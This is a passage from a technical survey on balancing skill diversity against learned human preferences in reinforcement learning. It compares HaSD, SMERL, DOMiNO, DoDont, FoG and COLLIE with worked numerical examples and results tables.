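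The comparisons cover whole segments, but the preference model scores a segment by adding up the scores of its steps, which limits the preferences about paths it can represent. Hussonnois and colleagues tested a preference for L-shaped paths, defined by a formula as a right angle between the agent's last three positions. A position and an action show where the agent is and where it will go next, but not where it came from, so they aren't enough to identify a corner. The agent could learn L-shaped skills only after the researchers included the last three positions in the state. Similarly, a person might want the robot to wash its gripper before touching food, but the model can learn this only if the state records whether the gripper is clean.

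### Choosing the balance after training

Nobody knows the right α in advance, and finding it by trial and error is slow. Each run took 24 hours on the simpler simulated robots and 72 hours on the legged ones, and each new run could also need new human labels. Hussonnois and colleagues developed a variant, α-HaSD, in which the policy, π(a|s,z,α), takes α as an extra input. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill code and one of five weights: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. After training, a user can change the weight without giving any more feedback.

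In the circular room, a weight of zero produced skills much like LSD's, which spread everywhere regardless of the hazards. As the weight rose, the skills matched the simulated human preferences more closely and covered less of the room. The policy behaved sensibly at weights between those used in training, such as 0.4, but failed at weights outside the training range. The researchers warn against negative weights in particular, because these reward the agent for doing the opposite of what people prefer.

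Hussonnois and colleagues suggest that different users could choose different weights, but every weight multiplies the same preference model. A user can therefore change how strongly the preferences count, but not what they are. For example, adjusting α cannot settle a disagreement between two people about whether the robot should enter the bedroom.

### Comparing skill sets that have two scores

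The researchers scored each set of skills on coverage and alignment. Coverage was again counted in floor squares, and alignment was the average reward the skills earned under the hand-written formula that stood in for a person.

With two scores, there may be no single best set. If set A has coverage 0.9 and alignment 0.3, and set B has coverage 0.4 and alignment 0.9, neither is better on both. One set *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of the sets that no other set dominates. A set C with coverage 0.6 and alignment 0.55 would join A and B on the front, but a set with coverage 0.3 and alignment 0.5 would not, because B scores higher on both.

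*Hypervolume* summarises a whole front as one number. With two scores, it is the area of all the score pairs that at least one set matches or exceeds, measured from a chosen reference point. If that point is zero, A covers a rectangle of area 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and B covers one of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The rectangles overlap by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the hypervolume is 0.51. Adding C raises it to 0.56. A larger hypervolume means the user has better compromises to choose from, although the number also depends on the reference point and on how each score is scaled.

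### Results in the room with hazards

In the circular room, the agent observed only its two coordinates, and each episode started at the centre and lasted 75 steps. At every step, the formula added the agent's distance from the centre to the length of its last move, and subtracted 1 if the agent was in a hazard. The alignment score therefore measures more than safety, and a skill that crosses a hazard on its way to the wall may score higher than one that stays safely near the centre. The formula also rewards travelling far, which LSD's diversity reward already encourages, so the two parts of HaSD's reward conflict only around the hazards.

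Hussonnois and colleagues compared HaSD, with a weight of 0.2, against LSD, DIAYN, CDP and SMERL. SMERL, from *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), adds a diversity reward only when a skill already performs nearly as well as possible. One version of SMERL received the true formula, and another learned it from comparisons, as HaSD did.

LSD had high coverage but low alignment. HaSD kept most of that coverage and was much better aligned. Both versions of SMERL were slightly better aligned than HaSD but covered significantly less of the room. DIAYN and CDP did worse than the other methods overall. The α-HaSD results lay on or close to the Pareto front.

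The researchers also tested whether the skills were useful. They retrained the skills from random starting positions, then trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing a new skill at every step. The controller earned a reward only for reaching the goal and received no information about hazards. The results below are averages of 1,000 goals over nine training runs.

| Skills available to the controller | Goals reached | Mean safety cost |
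|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with the true formula | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills cut the cost by 44% compared with LSD's, while the share of goals the controller reached fell by only one percentage point. The controller had no information about the hazards, so the improvement must have come from the skills. SMERL with learned preferences had the lowest cost, but its controller missed almost a third of the goals. Hussonnois and colleagues rank HaSD first by adding up each method's place in the two columns, which gives HaSD 4 and both LSD and SMERL with learned preferences 5. That ranking doesn't account for the size of the gaps, and someone who considers any contact with a hazard unacceptable would choose differently.

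The hazards stayed in the same places throughout. An agent that receives only coordinates can learn which parts of this room to avoid, but it cannot recognise a hazard that has moved. The test therefore shows that skills can transfer preferences to new goals in the same room, but not that they can do so in new rooms.

### How many labels the method needs

Most of these experiments placed no limit on the number of simulated labels. With fewer labels, HaSD's alignment fell, and with 40 it was about the same as that of LSD, which uses none. The reduction harmed SMERL with learned preferences more. Hussonnois and colleagues explain that SMERL prioritises performance, so a poor estimate of the reward misdirects the whole process, whereas HaSD can still learn from its diversity reward. The hypervolume of α-HaSD also shrank with fewer labels, although the agent could still produce a range of trade-offs.

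In the one test with human judgements, the researchers labelled 1,400 pairs of paths themselves. They compared pictures rather than videos and finished in an hour, or about 2.6 seconds per comparison. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to label the comparisons while the agent learned. The hypervolume was similar to the one from the hand-written formula, and they attribute the remaining difference to noise in this two-stage procedure.

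This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The judges had designed the task, and a path drawn on a map of four hazards is far easier to assess than a video of a robot handling a knife. The paths also came from earlier α-HaSD runs, so the judges saw a wide variety of competent behaviour from the start. In normal use, people would start with whatever the agent had learned in its opening phase.

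### Robots, boxes and a failed diversity reward

The researchers also tested HaSD in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning research. They used five bodies: a simple point robot, two kinds of car, a four-legged "doggo" and an ant. In a square room with hazards, the results for the point robot and the racing car resembled those in the circular room. LSD covered the most ground, HaSD offered a better compromise between diversity and preferences, and α-HaSD produced a range of other compromises.

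LSD failed on the ordinary car, the doggo and the ant. Its skills hardly moved these robots, so they scored well on safety. HaSD, which contains the same diversity reward, had to rely mostly on its preference reward to get them moving. This worked because the simulated preferences favoured long journeys. If those preferences had depended only on avoiding hazards, a robot that never moved would have been perfectly aligned, and neither part of the reward would have taught it to move.

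In another room, the robot could push a box, and the simulated judge preferred clips in which the box moved far from its starting point. The researchers measured coverage by counting the floor squares visited by the box rather than the robot. With all five robot bodies, HaSD's skills moved the box over more of the room than LSD's did. Preferences therefore increased coverage in this test, whereas they usually reduced it in the hazard tests.

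The difference arises because LSD can earn its reward by moving the robot and leaving the box alone. The preference reward directed the agent toward the box, and the diversity reward then encouraged it to push in different directions. Part of the gain is built into the test, since the judge's formula explicitly rewarded moving the box. But one long push repeated under every code would satisfy a formula that rewards distance, so the formula alone doesn't explain the variety of the pushes.

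### Why the weight depends on the reward's scale

In the earlier example, set A scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.3 for alignment, while set B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A weighted sum that multiplies alignment by α gives A a total of 0.9 + 0.3α and B a total of 0.4 + 0.9α. The totals are equal when 0.5 = 0.6α, or α ≈ 0.83. A has the higher total below that value, and B has the higher total above it.

Now suppose that the preference model has learned the same ranking but with numbers twice as large. Alignment becomes 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B, and the totals are equal when 0.5 = 1.2α. The switch now happens at α = 0.42. A weight of 0.6 selects A with one model and B with the other, although the two models agree about which behaviour is better. (HaSD adds up rewards step by step rather than final scores, but the same arithmetic applies.)

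The comparisons may do little to fix this scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, if two segments' totals differ by 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the better one is 73%. Doubling the difference raises that chance to 88%. If the person always chooses the better segment, this doubling reduces the training loss from 0.31 to 0.13, and doubling again reduces it to 0.02. With perfectly consistent labels, a larger scale always fits slightly better, so the final scale depends on when training stops and how the engineer has set up the network. An engineer can cap the network's output, but then the cap determines the scale.

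Inconsistent labels determine the scale of the learned reward better than consistent ones. If a person chooses the better segment 73% of the time, the average loss is 0.58 when the predicted rewards of the two segments differ by 1 and 0.67 when they differ by 2, so training will settle near a difference of 1. A simulated judge that always selects the segment with the higher total reward makes no such mistakes, so its labels make the ranking easier to learn but leave the scale less certain than a person's labels would.

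The balance between diversity and preference rewards also depends on episode length. A robot that walks to a spot 5 metres away and stays there can earn a total of 5 in diversity reward, however long it stays. If the preference model gives that spot 1 per step, the preference total grows with every step the robot stays. Discounting later rewards reduces this effect but does not remove it. Episodes lasted 75 steps in the circular room and 400 in the room with the box, so the same weight of 0.2 may not have produced the same balance in both.

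A published value of α is therefore not very useful for choosing the weight for another robot or preference model. Training with several weights and comparing the resulting behaviour, as α-HaSD allows, is more informative.

### Requiring good performance first

The alternative to a weighted sum is to set a minimum level of performance and look for varied behaviours that meet it. SMERL was an early version of this idea. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a forest with several paths. An ordinary agent learns the shortest path and is stuck if a tree falls across it, while an agent that has also learned slightly longer paths can switch to one of those.

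SMERL first trains an ordinary agent on the task and records its best return, R\*. It then trains a set of skills with the reward

r = r_task + c·1[R(z) ≥ R\* − ε]·(log q(z|s) − log p(z))

R(z) is the return of skill z, and the last bracket is DIAYN's diversity reward. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the shortest path earns 100 and ε is 10, a skill that earns 95 receives the diversity reward and a skill that earns 80 does not. The constant c sets the size of the diversity reward for skills that qualify.

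Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper in an unchanged environment, with five skills for each. Then they put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint or disabled some of the motors. The agent tried each skill once in the changed environment and kept the best. SMERL did at least as well as an ordinary agent in every kind of test, and its performance fell more slowly as the changes grew. When the changes were large, all the methods usually failed.

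The skills' individual scores show why it helps to keep several. With no force on the half-cheetah's joint, skill 5 was the best of the five, with a return of −72, and skill 3 was the worst, with −133. At a force of 500, skill 3 was the best, with −284, while skill 5 fell to −670. Keeping only the best skill from training would have meant discarding the one that did best at that force.

Kumar and colleagues also tried adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward. This usually performed no better than SMERL and sometimes worse, but it did better on the walker with disabled motors and somewhat better on the walker with an obstacle. The experiments used three training runs per method, so they support SMERL's advantage only as a general tendency.

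The theory behind SMERL covers fewer kinds of environmental change than the experiments test. It applies when the best policy for the changed environment would follow the same path in the original environment and earn within ε of the maximum return there. This includes a fallen tree if the next-best path is only slightly longer, but not a flood that makes the robot swim.

### DOMiNO's minimum return

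In SMERL, the engineer must choose both ε and c. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, removed the second choice by treating the minimum as a constraint:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ k·v\* for every skill i

Here v(πᵢ) is the return of skill i, v\* is the best return, and k is a fraction such as 0.9. To measure diversity, DOMiNO records the average joint positions and speeds that each skill produces, written ψᵢ, and calculates how far each skill is from its nearest neighbour:

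Diversity = ½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²

One skill is trained only on the task reward, and its return serves as the estimate of v\*. Every other skill has its own weight on the task reward, which rises during training when the skill's return is below the minimum and falls when it is above, so that training focuses on diversity once the skill performs well enough.

With k at 0.9, a simulated walker learned ten ways of standing, including on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread and while stamping. Lowering k allowed more variety. Zahavy and colleagues also tried a fixed weighted sum in place of the changing weights. As they varied its weight, the result switched abruptly from a diverse set that performed badly to one that performed well but had little diversity.

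Set C, with 0.6 for coverage and 0.55 for alignment, shows how such jumps can occur. C lies on the Pareto front, but in a weighted sum it beats A only if α is above 1.2 and beats B only if α is below 0.57. No weight satisfies both conditions, so changing α switches the choice directly from A to B. Requiring an alignment of at least 0.5 rules out A, and C is then chosen because it has more coverage than B.

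SMERL could match DOMiNO's best results on the walker, but only after careful tuning, and the best value of c for ten skills produced no diversity with other numbers of skills. Given this sensitivity, SMERL's low coverage in the circular room might have improved with a different ε or c, so that result does not show that setting a minimum always reduces coverage more than using a weighted sum.

Zahavy and colleagues repeated the robustness test with changes to the walker's body and surroundings. The DOMiNO agent tried each of its ten skills ten times, then chose the best. It matched a single ordinary policy when the changes were small, and scored up to 1.5 to 2 times as much as that policy as the changes grew. The researchers do not claim that DOMiNO is better than earlier methods in general.

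### Setting a minimum for a learned reward

SMERL and DOMiNO both assume a task reward with known units, which a preference model does not provide. Preference comparisons leave some aspects of the reward undetermined, and each method is sensitive to a different one.

DOMiNO's minimum is a fraction of the best return, so doubling all the rewards doesn't change which skills pass, but adding a constant can. If the best skill averages 1 per step and another averages 0.8, the second fails a 90% minimum. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes no predicted comparison between segments of equal length, but it raises the averages to 2 and 1.8, so the second skill passes. The rule also fails if the best return is negative, as it was for SMERL's half-cheetah, because 90% of −72 is about −65, which is higher than the best return. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) accordingly assumes that the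 best return is positive when it describes DOMiNO's rule.

SMERL's minimum has the opposite weakness. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which skills meet the minimum if episodes have the same length, because R(z) and R\* rise equally. But doubling the rewards doubles the gap between a good skill and the best one, so a skill that was within ε of the best may no longer be.

| Rule | If every learned reward doubles | If every step gains the same constant |
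|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (HaSD) | Preferences count twice as much | No change |
| Within ε of the best return (SMERL) | Fewer skills may qualify | No change |
| At least a fraction k of the best return (DOMiNO) | The same skills qualify | Different skills may qualify |

Even when the units are known, one limit may not suit every task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test that applied the same limit on safety cost to six simulated tasks. On two of them, pushing an object and pressing buttons, returns fell to near zero for every method. This included a method that was given the true cost, so the failure came from the limit itself rather than from errors in learning the cost.

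### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept the minimum and focused on its practical problems. *Dual-Force* (2025) applies DOMiNO's constraint to recorded data. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses recorded data, but gives more weight to better trajectories, so the agent looks for variety mainly among those.

Most of DOMiNO's original tests involved walking, where one good gait can change gradually into another. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) tested DOMiNO on a simulated robot arm and found much less variety. In a task where the robot could press a button with different parts of its arm, all the skills in a set often used the same part. The other ways of pressing were also good, but the agent could reach them only by passing through behaviour that earned little or no reward. DOMiNO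 permits any skill above the minimum, but it gives the agent no way to find one far from its current behaviour.

Braun and colleagues then made the penalty for collisions much larger. DOMiNO's skills stopped touching the button at all, and their returns fell to near zero. A human judge who reacts strongly to every bump could have the same effect. To avoid this, the researchers first searched for varied, successful movements, using smooth paths with few adjustable points, and then trained the skills on those movements. Across four tasks, this gave about 1.5 times the diversity of the best competing method at similar performance. All of the skills trained this way still solved the button task under the larger penalty.

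*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) adjusts the balance automatically by learning the weight on METRA's diversity reward from the task reward. The aim is to raise the weight when diversity helps the agent solve the task and lower it when diversity gets in the way. As training progressed, a growing share of the skills solved the task, so the user's choice of skill mattered less. This suits an engineer who wants one difficult task done, but the method uses diversity as a way to solve that task and may discard it afterwards.

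*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, a method that learns varied skills on a real robot under a separate safety constraint that people define by hand. In tests with nine kinds of damage, URSA did not consistently beat the alternatives, although its performance declined less overall. Some of its skills used similar gaits that depended on the same limbs, so a single fault could disable several of them. Hussonnois and colleagues object that hand-defined constraints cover only the dangers someone has thought of, but URSA's constraint does apply from the start of training.

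Setting a minimum can give the same result as using a weighted sum. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proves that, for language models, staying as close as possible to the original model while meeting a minimum average reward leads to the same form of solution as the usual weighted objective. The result depends as much on what the system maximises while meeting the minimum as on the minimum itself.

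GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, question whether diversity should have its own reward. They point out that a diversity bonus can rank a varied policy with poor results above a less varied one with good results. Sets A and B show this at α = 0.5, where A totals 1.05 and B totals 0.85, although A's alignment is only a third of B's. GX-Chen and colleagues propose instead that an agent should vary its behaviour because it is uncertain what people want.

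Their method uses several possible reward functions instead of one. The agent makes several attempts and is scored on its best attempt under each reward function. Suppose a person is equally likely to want the robot in the kitchen or the bedroom, and the right room scores 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot gets two attempts. If it always goes to the kitchen, its expected score is 0.5. If it chooses between the two rooms at random each time, it has a 0.75 probability of reaching the right room at least once, so its expected score is 0.75. Visiting a third room that nobody could want would not raise the score.

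GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on single-step choices and on language models, not on robots that learn skills over many steps. HaSD already trains three preference networks, which could in principle supply the different reward functions. Hussonnois and colleagues use them only to estimate a single reward, so HaSD gives the agent no extra reason to try both possibilities where the networks disagree.

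## Scaling the diversity reward by how desirable a state is

HaSD adds a preference reward to a diversity reward, so someone has to find a weight that suits the scale of both. Other methods multiply instead. They give each state a *desirability score*, w(s), and pay the agent

r = w(s)·(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The score multiplies METRA's diversity reward, so movement earns the full reward where the score is 1, a tenth of it where the score is 0.1, and nothing where the score is 0.

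Suppose METRA gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step along the hall. After scaling, ten steps on clear floor with a desirability score of 1 earn 10, and ten steps on broken glass with a score of 0.1 earn 1. Standing still earns nothing anywhere, so the robot can't collect reward by staying in a good spot, which it can do under HaSD.

The scale of the scores matters less than it does in a weighted sum. Doubling every score doubles every reward, so the same behaviour remains optimal if we ignore the learning algorithm's bonus for random action. But the position of zero matters a great deal. Adding 1 to both scores in the example makes them 2 and 1.1, so clear floor is worth less than twice as much as glass instead of ten times as much. Comparisons between clips don't determine this constant, so someone has to choose a zero before a preference model can supply the score.

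A low score also doesn't penalise the robot. If the glass has a score of 0, a robot that crosses it in four steps misses only the reward it could have earned in four steps elsewhere. If going around wastes more than four steps, the robot earns more in a fixed-length episode by walking over the glass. HaSD can penalise every step on the glass because its preference reward can be negative.

### Why multiplying nearly amounts to changing distances

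METRA lets φ change by at most 1 per step. Instead of multiplying the reward by w(s), one could keep METRA's formula and change this limit to w(s). Ten steps of clear floor could then span 10 units of the skill space and ten steps of glass only 1, so good regions would take up more of the space than bad ones. A robot that crosses the clear floor and then the glass would earn a total reward of at most 10 + 1 = 11 under either scheme.

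Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, start from the changed limit and derive the multiplied reward from it. They replace φ(s) with w(s)·φ′(s), where φ′ obeys METRA's usual limit of 1. Over one step, the change in φ becomes

w(s′)φ′(s′) − w(s)φ′(s) = w(s)(φ′(s′) − φ′(s)) + (w(s′) − w(s))φ′(s′)

The first term on the right is the multiplied reward. The other term is zero only if neighbouring states have the same score. *COLLIE* assumes that the score changes smoothly from one state to the next, and so describes the two schemes as nearly equivalent.

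The leftover term matters when two routes lead to the same place. Suppose two ten-step corridors connect the hall to the kitchen, one clear and one strewn with glass. If the scores change the distances, the glass corridor limits the distance between the hall and the kitchen to at most 1 unit, so the robot earns at most 1 by either route. With the multiplied reward, it can earn 10 through the clear corridor and only 1 over the glass, which is what people would want. In principle, though, it could also keep going out through the clear corridor and returning over the glass, earning a net 10 − 1 = 9 each time, whereas METRA's own reward for a round trip is zero.

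Kim and colleagues multiply the diversity reward by the score so that the score affects the reward from the first step. When the score only changes the distances, it influences the agent through φ, which takes time to learn. A simulated four-legged robot trained that way got worse at running early on and took a long time to stand up again. Multiplying by the score adds only one line to METRA's code.

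### A score from eight videos

DoDont, the method of Kim and colleagues, learns the score from videos. Most of their experiments used four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that two successive frames come from a video of wanted behaviour. The classifier stays fixed while the agent learns its skills.

In one test, the wanted videos showed a four-legged robot running and the unwanted ones showed random movement. The agent learned to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed only a few directions. Guidance widened coverage in this test, as METRA mostly learned to roll and covered less ground. One video of each kind was enough to teach running. When Kim and colleagues raised every score below 0.5 to 0.5, the agent took much longer to learn the wanted behaviour.

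These videos need no labels for actions or rewards, but to make the wanted ones for the running robots, Kim and colleagues first trained expert agents on the true task reward for over 2 million steps. That requires already having a formula for the wanted behaviour. They acknowledge that videos from the agent's own environment are not readily available in real applications, and suggest training on ordinary footage instead.

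### A score from a foundation model

FoG, a method by Yang and colleagues, takes the score from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text or images. If the state is a list of numbers, ChatGPT or Claude uses a description of the task to write a short program that scores the state. For the half-cheetah, the program tested whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees.

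If the agent has only camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image matches a piece of text. The score is 1 when the image is closer to "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" than to "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". Otherwise the score is lower, and Yang and colleagues usually set it to 0.

Written descriptions can describe behaviours that are hard to put into a formula. Yang and colleagues asked for a "twisted" humanoid and showed ten people pairs of videos, one from FoG and one from METRA. They picked FoG's as more twisted 90% of the time. In a similar test with a humanoid held upright by a string, they judged FoG's posture to be closer to running 70% of the time. In both cases the FoG agent still learned to move in different directions. The judges assessed only the finished skills, and CLIP provided all the guidance during training.

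Combining descriptions worked less well. Yang and colleagues tried to make the cheetah both avoid flipping and stay out of the area on the right, scoring a state 1 only if it met both conditions. The cheetah stopped flipping but still went right. They report that imposing several conditions at once can restrict exploration so much that the agent meets only one of them or stops moving.

### A score from a few labelled states

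*COLLIE* needs neither expert videos nor a separately trained model. While the agent practises, a labeller rates short segments of its behaviour as bad, neutral or good, and the program gives the same label to every state in the segment. To score a new state, it finds the nearest labelled state of each kind, measuring distance in METRA's learned space φ. If those distances are d_bad, d_neutral and d_good, the score is

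w(s) = (0·e^(−d_bad) + 1·e^(−d_neutral) + 2·e^(−d_good)) / (e^(−d_bad) + e^(−d_neutral) + e^(−d_good))

This is a weighted average of 0, 1 and 2, with more weight on nearer labels. With distances of 3, 1 and 0.5, the score is (0.368 + 1.213) / (0.050 + 0.368 + 0.607), or about 1.54. Equal distances give a score of 1, which leaves METRA's reward unchanged. With the distances reversed, so that the bad state is nearest, the score is about 0.46.

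The method assumes that states a few steps apart are usually about equally desirable. Distance in raw state variables is a poor guide to whether two states are equally desirable, since an upright robot and a fallen one at the same spot may differ only in a few angles. *COLLIE* performed about half as well on the two tasks tested when it used this distance instead.

The score depends only on the differences between the three distances. Distances of 103, 101 and 100.5 also give 1.54, even though such a state is far from anything the labeller has seen. *COLLIE* reduces this problem by asking the labeller about the segments least like those already labelled. In one of its tests, choosing segments at random instead cut the result by almost half.

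*COLLIE* also proves that if the best possible classifier would mislabel 10% of states, giving each state the label of its nearest example mislabels at most 18.5%. But the proof assumes independently drawn examples whose number grows without limit. The experiments mostly used 40 segments, selected to differ from one another, so the proof is weak evidence of how accurate the scores were in practice.

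### How often the cheetah flipped

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated cheetah that received only camera images. The guidance was meant to stop it flipping over. METRA's cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes and DoDont's in over 35%. FoG's flipped least and covered about as much ground as the other two. Each result is an average of three training runs.

Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on the foundation model's scores without a diversity reward. It learned static postures and hardly moved. The agent had only one skill, so the test could not have produced a varied set, but it does show that the cheetah did not learn to run from the scores alone. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to the step-to-step noise in the scores. In FoG, a noisy score can be useful because the diversity reward already makes the agent move.

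The cheetah flipped more often when Yang and colleagues raised the score for undesirable states from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, because flipping earned a larger share of the full reward. On a four-legged robot, however, a score of 0.1 worked better than 0. With 0, the robot flipped in under 20% of episodes but almost always stayed near its starting point. With 0.1, it never flipped and covered much more ground. A score of 0 removes all reward for moving through a bad state, including the reward for moving towards a better one.

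Replacing the two fixed scores with a graded one gave poor results. The graded score is e^a/(e^a + e^b), where a and b are the image's similarities to the wanted and unwanted descriptions. If these are 0.25 and 0.20, the score is 0.51, and swapping them gives 0.49. An upright cheetah would get only about 5% more reward than one on its back.

Yang and colleagues also tested randomly swapping the scores of good and bad states with a chosen probability. The agent flipped more often as the errors increased, but coverage stayed at 29 cells and fell only to 26.7 when half of the scores were wrong, at which point the score contains no information about posture. An engineer who watched only coverage would hardly notice that the guidance had stopped working.

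A hand-written score can work better than one from a foundation model. When the aim was to keep the robots out of a marked area, a score of 1 inside the safe area and 0 outside did better than FoG. A score that discourages flipping is harder to write by hand. Kim and colleagues tried one that rewarded running and subtracted a penalty for flipping, but the cheetah's normal running motion sometimes triggered the penalty, and the cheetah did not learn to run properly.

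### A classifier that relied on the colour of the ground

DoDont's high rate of flipping came from its classifier. The floor in these simulations changes colour from place to place so that an agent that receives only images can tell where it is. The people who chose the videos wanted the classifier to separate upright postures from flipped ones. It used the colour of the ground instead, and gave high scores to flipped postures that had not appeared in the videos.

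Kim and colleagues had anticipated this shortcut. In their own posture experiments, they gave the classifier images with a plain floor and gave the agent its position and joint angles as numbers. Yang and colleagues gave both the classifier and the agent coloured images, because FoG receives nothing else, and they say this is why DoDont did so much worse than in the original paper. The result is therefore a fair test of DoDont with images alone, which is not how its developers used it.

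The failure is a simple case of a wrong specification. With only eight videos, the wanted and unwanted behaviour can easily happen on differently coloured parts of the floor. The classifier can then separate the two groups just as accurately by colour as by posture, and nothing in the labels favours posture. Yang and colleagues trained it until it classified more than 97% of its examples correctly, so its accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

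A score like this rewards the agent for flipping on the approved colour and gives it little reward for running upright elsewhere. The agent may lose good behaviour that nobody meant to exclude, and the loss would be hard to trace because every video had the right label. Filming both kinds of behaviour on every part of the floor would remove this particular shortcut, but only if someone had thought of floor colour beforehand.

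In other experiments, colour was the relevant feature. To keep the cheetah out of one area, Yang and colleagues gave CLIP descriptions such as "The underneath plane is Yellow-Orange". An image feature can therefore matter in one task and be irrelevant in another. People can specify the feature they mean in a written description, whereas a handful of videos may fit more than one interpretation.

### Safe coverage with 40 labelled segments

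An agent that avoids hazards can have lower coverage than one that ignores them. Kim and colleagues introduced *safe coverage*, which adds 1 for each safe cell visited and subtracts 1 for each hazardous one.

*COLLIE* used this measure on the simulated Ant, with 40 labelled segments of 20 states each. In Ant North, only the quarter of the floor facing north counted as safe. In Ant Range, the safe area was a circle of radius 20, and in Ant Hole it was everything outside four round holes. A program applied these rules and labelled a segment bad if any state in it was bad, so one bad state could give up to 19 acceptable states a bad label.

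The developers also report what share of the visited cells was safe, which can be combined with safe coverage to estimate the number of safe and unsafe cells. If METRA's safe coverage score in Ant Hole is 1,179 and 74.7% of its cells were safe, it visited about 2,390 cells, about 1,780 of them safe. The last two columns below come from this calculation and are approximate because it uses averages over five training runs.

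| Task | Method | Safe coverage | Safe cells | Hazardous cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant North | METRA | −1,426 | 490 | 1,920 |
| Ant North | DoDont (online) | 1,307 | 1,410 | 100 |
| Ant North | COLLIE | 1,333 | 1,380 | 40 |
| Ant Range | METRA | −1,247 | 570 | 1,820 |
| Ant Range | DoDont (online) | −428 | 590 | 1,020 |
| Ant Range | COLLIE | 362 | 470 | 110 |
| Ant Hole | METRA | 1,179 | 1,780 | 600 |
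| Ant Hole | DoDont (online) | 1,132 | 1,420 | 290 |
| Ant Hole | COLLIE | 1,149 | 1,280 | 130 |

In Ant North, *COLLIE* reached nearly three times as many safe cells as METRA. METRA spread its skills in every direction, while *COLLIE* used all of its skills to explore the north. *COLLIE*'s lead over DoDont in Ant North is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The two guided methods differ clearly in Ant Range, because DoDont's agent kept leaving the circle.

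The comparison with DoDont used no expert videos. *COLLIE* instead trained DoDont's classifier on recordings of what the agent had done so far and updated it as more arrived. *COLLIE* made better use of such recordings on some tasks, but the results don't show how the two methods compare when good videos are available.

Ant Hole is the most informative case on narrowing. Unguided METRA scored slightly higher than *COLLIE* on safe coverage, although the gap is again well within the variation between runs. *COLLIE* avoided about 470 hazardous cells that METRA entered, but it also missed about 500 safe ones, more than a quarter of METRA's total. These differences almost cancel out in the safe coverage score, but they matter differently to different users. Someone whose robot would break in a hole would gladly give up the safe cells, while someone exploring in a simulator might prefer to keep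 them.

Some of the area that *COLLIE*'s skills missed lay behind the holes. The skills of an agent with hand-written scores did not reach it either, so better labels alone would not have extended *COLLIE*'s reach there.

With fewer labels, safe coverage fell and became less predictable. In Ant North it dropped from 1,333 with 40 labels to 1,036 with 20 and 801 with 10, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 129 to 654. In Ant Hole it dropped from 1,149 to 830 and then 766. The developers describe 10 or 20 labels as effective, which is reasonable for Ant North. In Ant Hole, however, agents with so few labels scored well below unguided METRA's 1,179 on the developers' own measure.

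People also labelled segments in one test. They viewed the ant's paths on a map, read a description of the Ant Range task and gave 40 labels per run. Safe coverage was 361, almost the same as the 362 from the program's labels. The labellers were applying a rule the developers had written, so the test shows that people can follow such a rule accurately, but not what would happen if they judged by their own preferences.

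Safe coverage depends on the same rules. The southern area in Ant North contains nothing harmful, yet entering any cell there loses the agent a point, and most of METRA's negative score comes from walking across ordinary floor. If the designers had overlooked a real hazard in the north, the agent would have gained points for entering it. A high score shows that the agent explored widely within the area its designers marked, but not that they marked the right area.

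### Does multiplying work better than adding?

DoDont and *COLLIE* both test adding the score to METRA's reward instead of multiplying the reward by it. On the cheetah, none of the weights Kim and colleagues tried for the added score worked as well as multiplication. *COLLIE* reached 1,161 with addition and 1,333 with multiplication in Ant North. In Ant Hole, it reached 354 with addition and 1,149 with multiplication.

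The second test used no adjustable weight. METRA's reward is at most 1 per step, while *COLLIE*'s score can approach 2, so an ant standing in a good place could earn more from the score than it could by travelling. Kim and colleagues concede that addition might work as well with careful tuning. These results suggest that multiplication is easier to set up. Neither paper tested a version like α-HaSD, which learns several weights in one run, so the results are not evidence against it.

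### Using a constraint to keep skills safe

Multiplying the diversity reward by a desirability score can make dangerous movement unrewarding, but it can't limit how often the danger occurs. *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), from a different group than DoDont, sets such a limit. Its method searches for the most diverse skills that keep the probability of being in an unsafe state below a chosen value ε.

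An engineer first writes a rule I(s) that equals 1 if a state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A network called the *safety critic* then learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state later:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here E is the average over what may happen next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of distant events. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to drop a box in three steps, the estimate is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the chance of that drop is 50%, the estimate is about 0.36. The estimate therefore gives warning before the accident, whereas a desirability score for a single state is low only when the robot is in or near a bad state.

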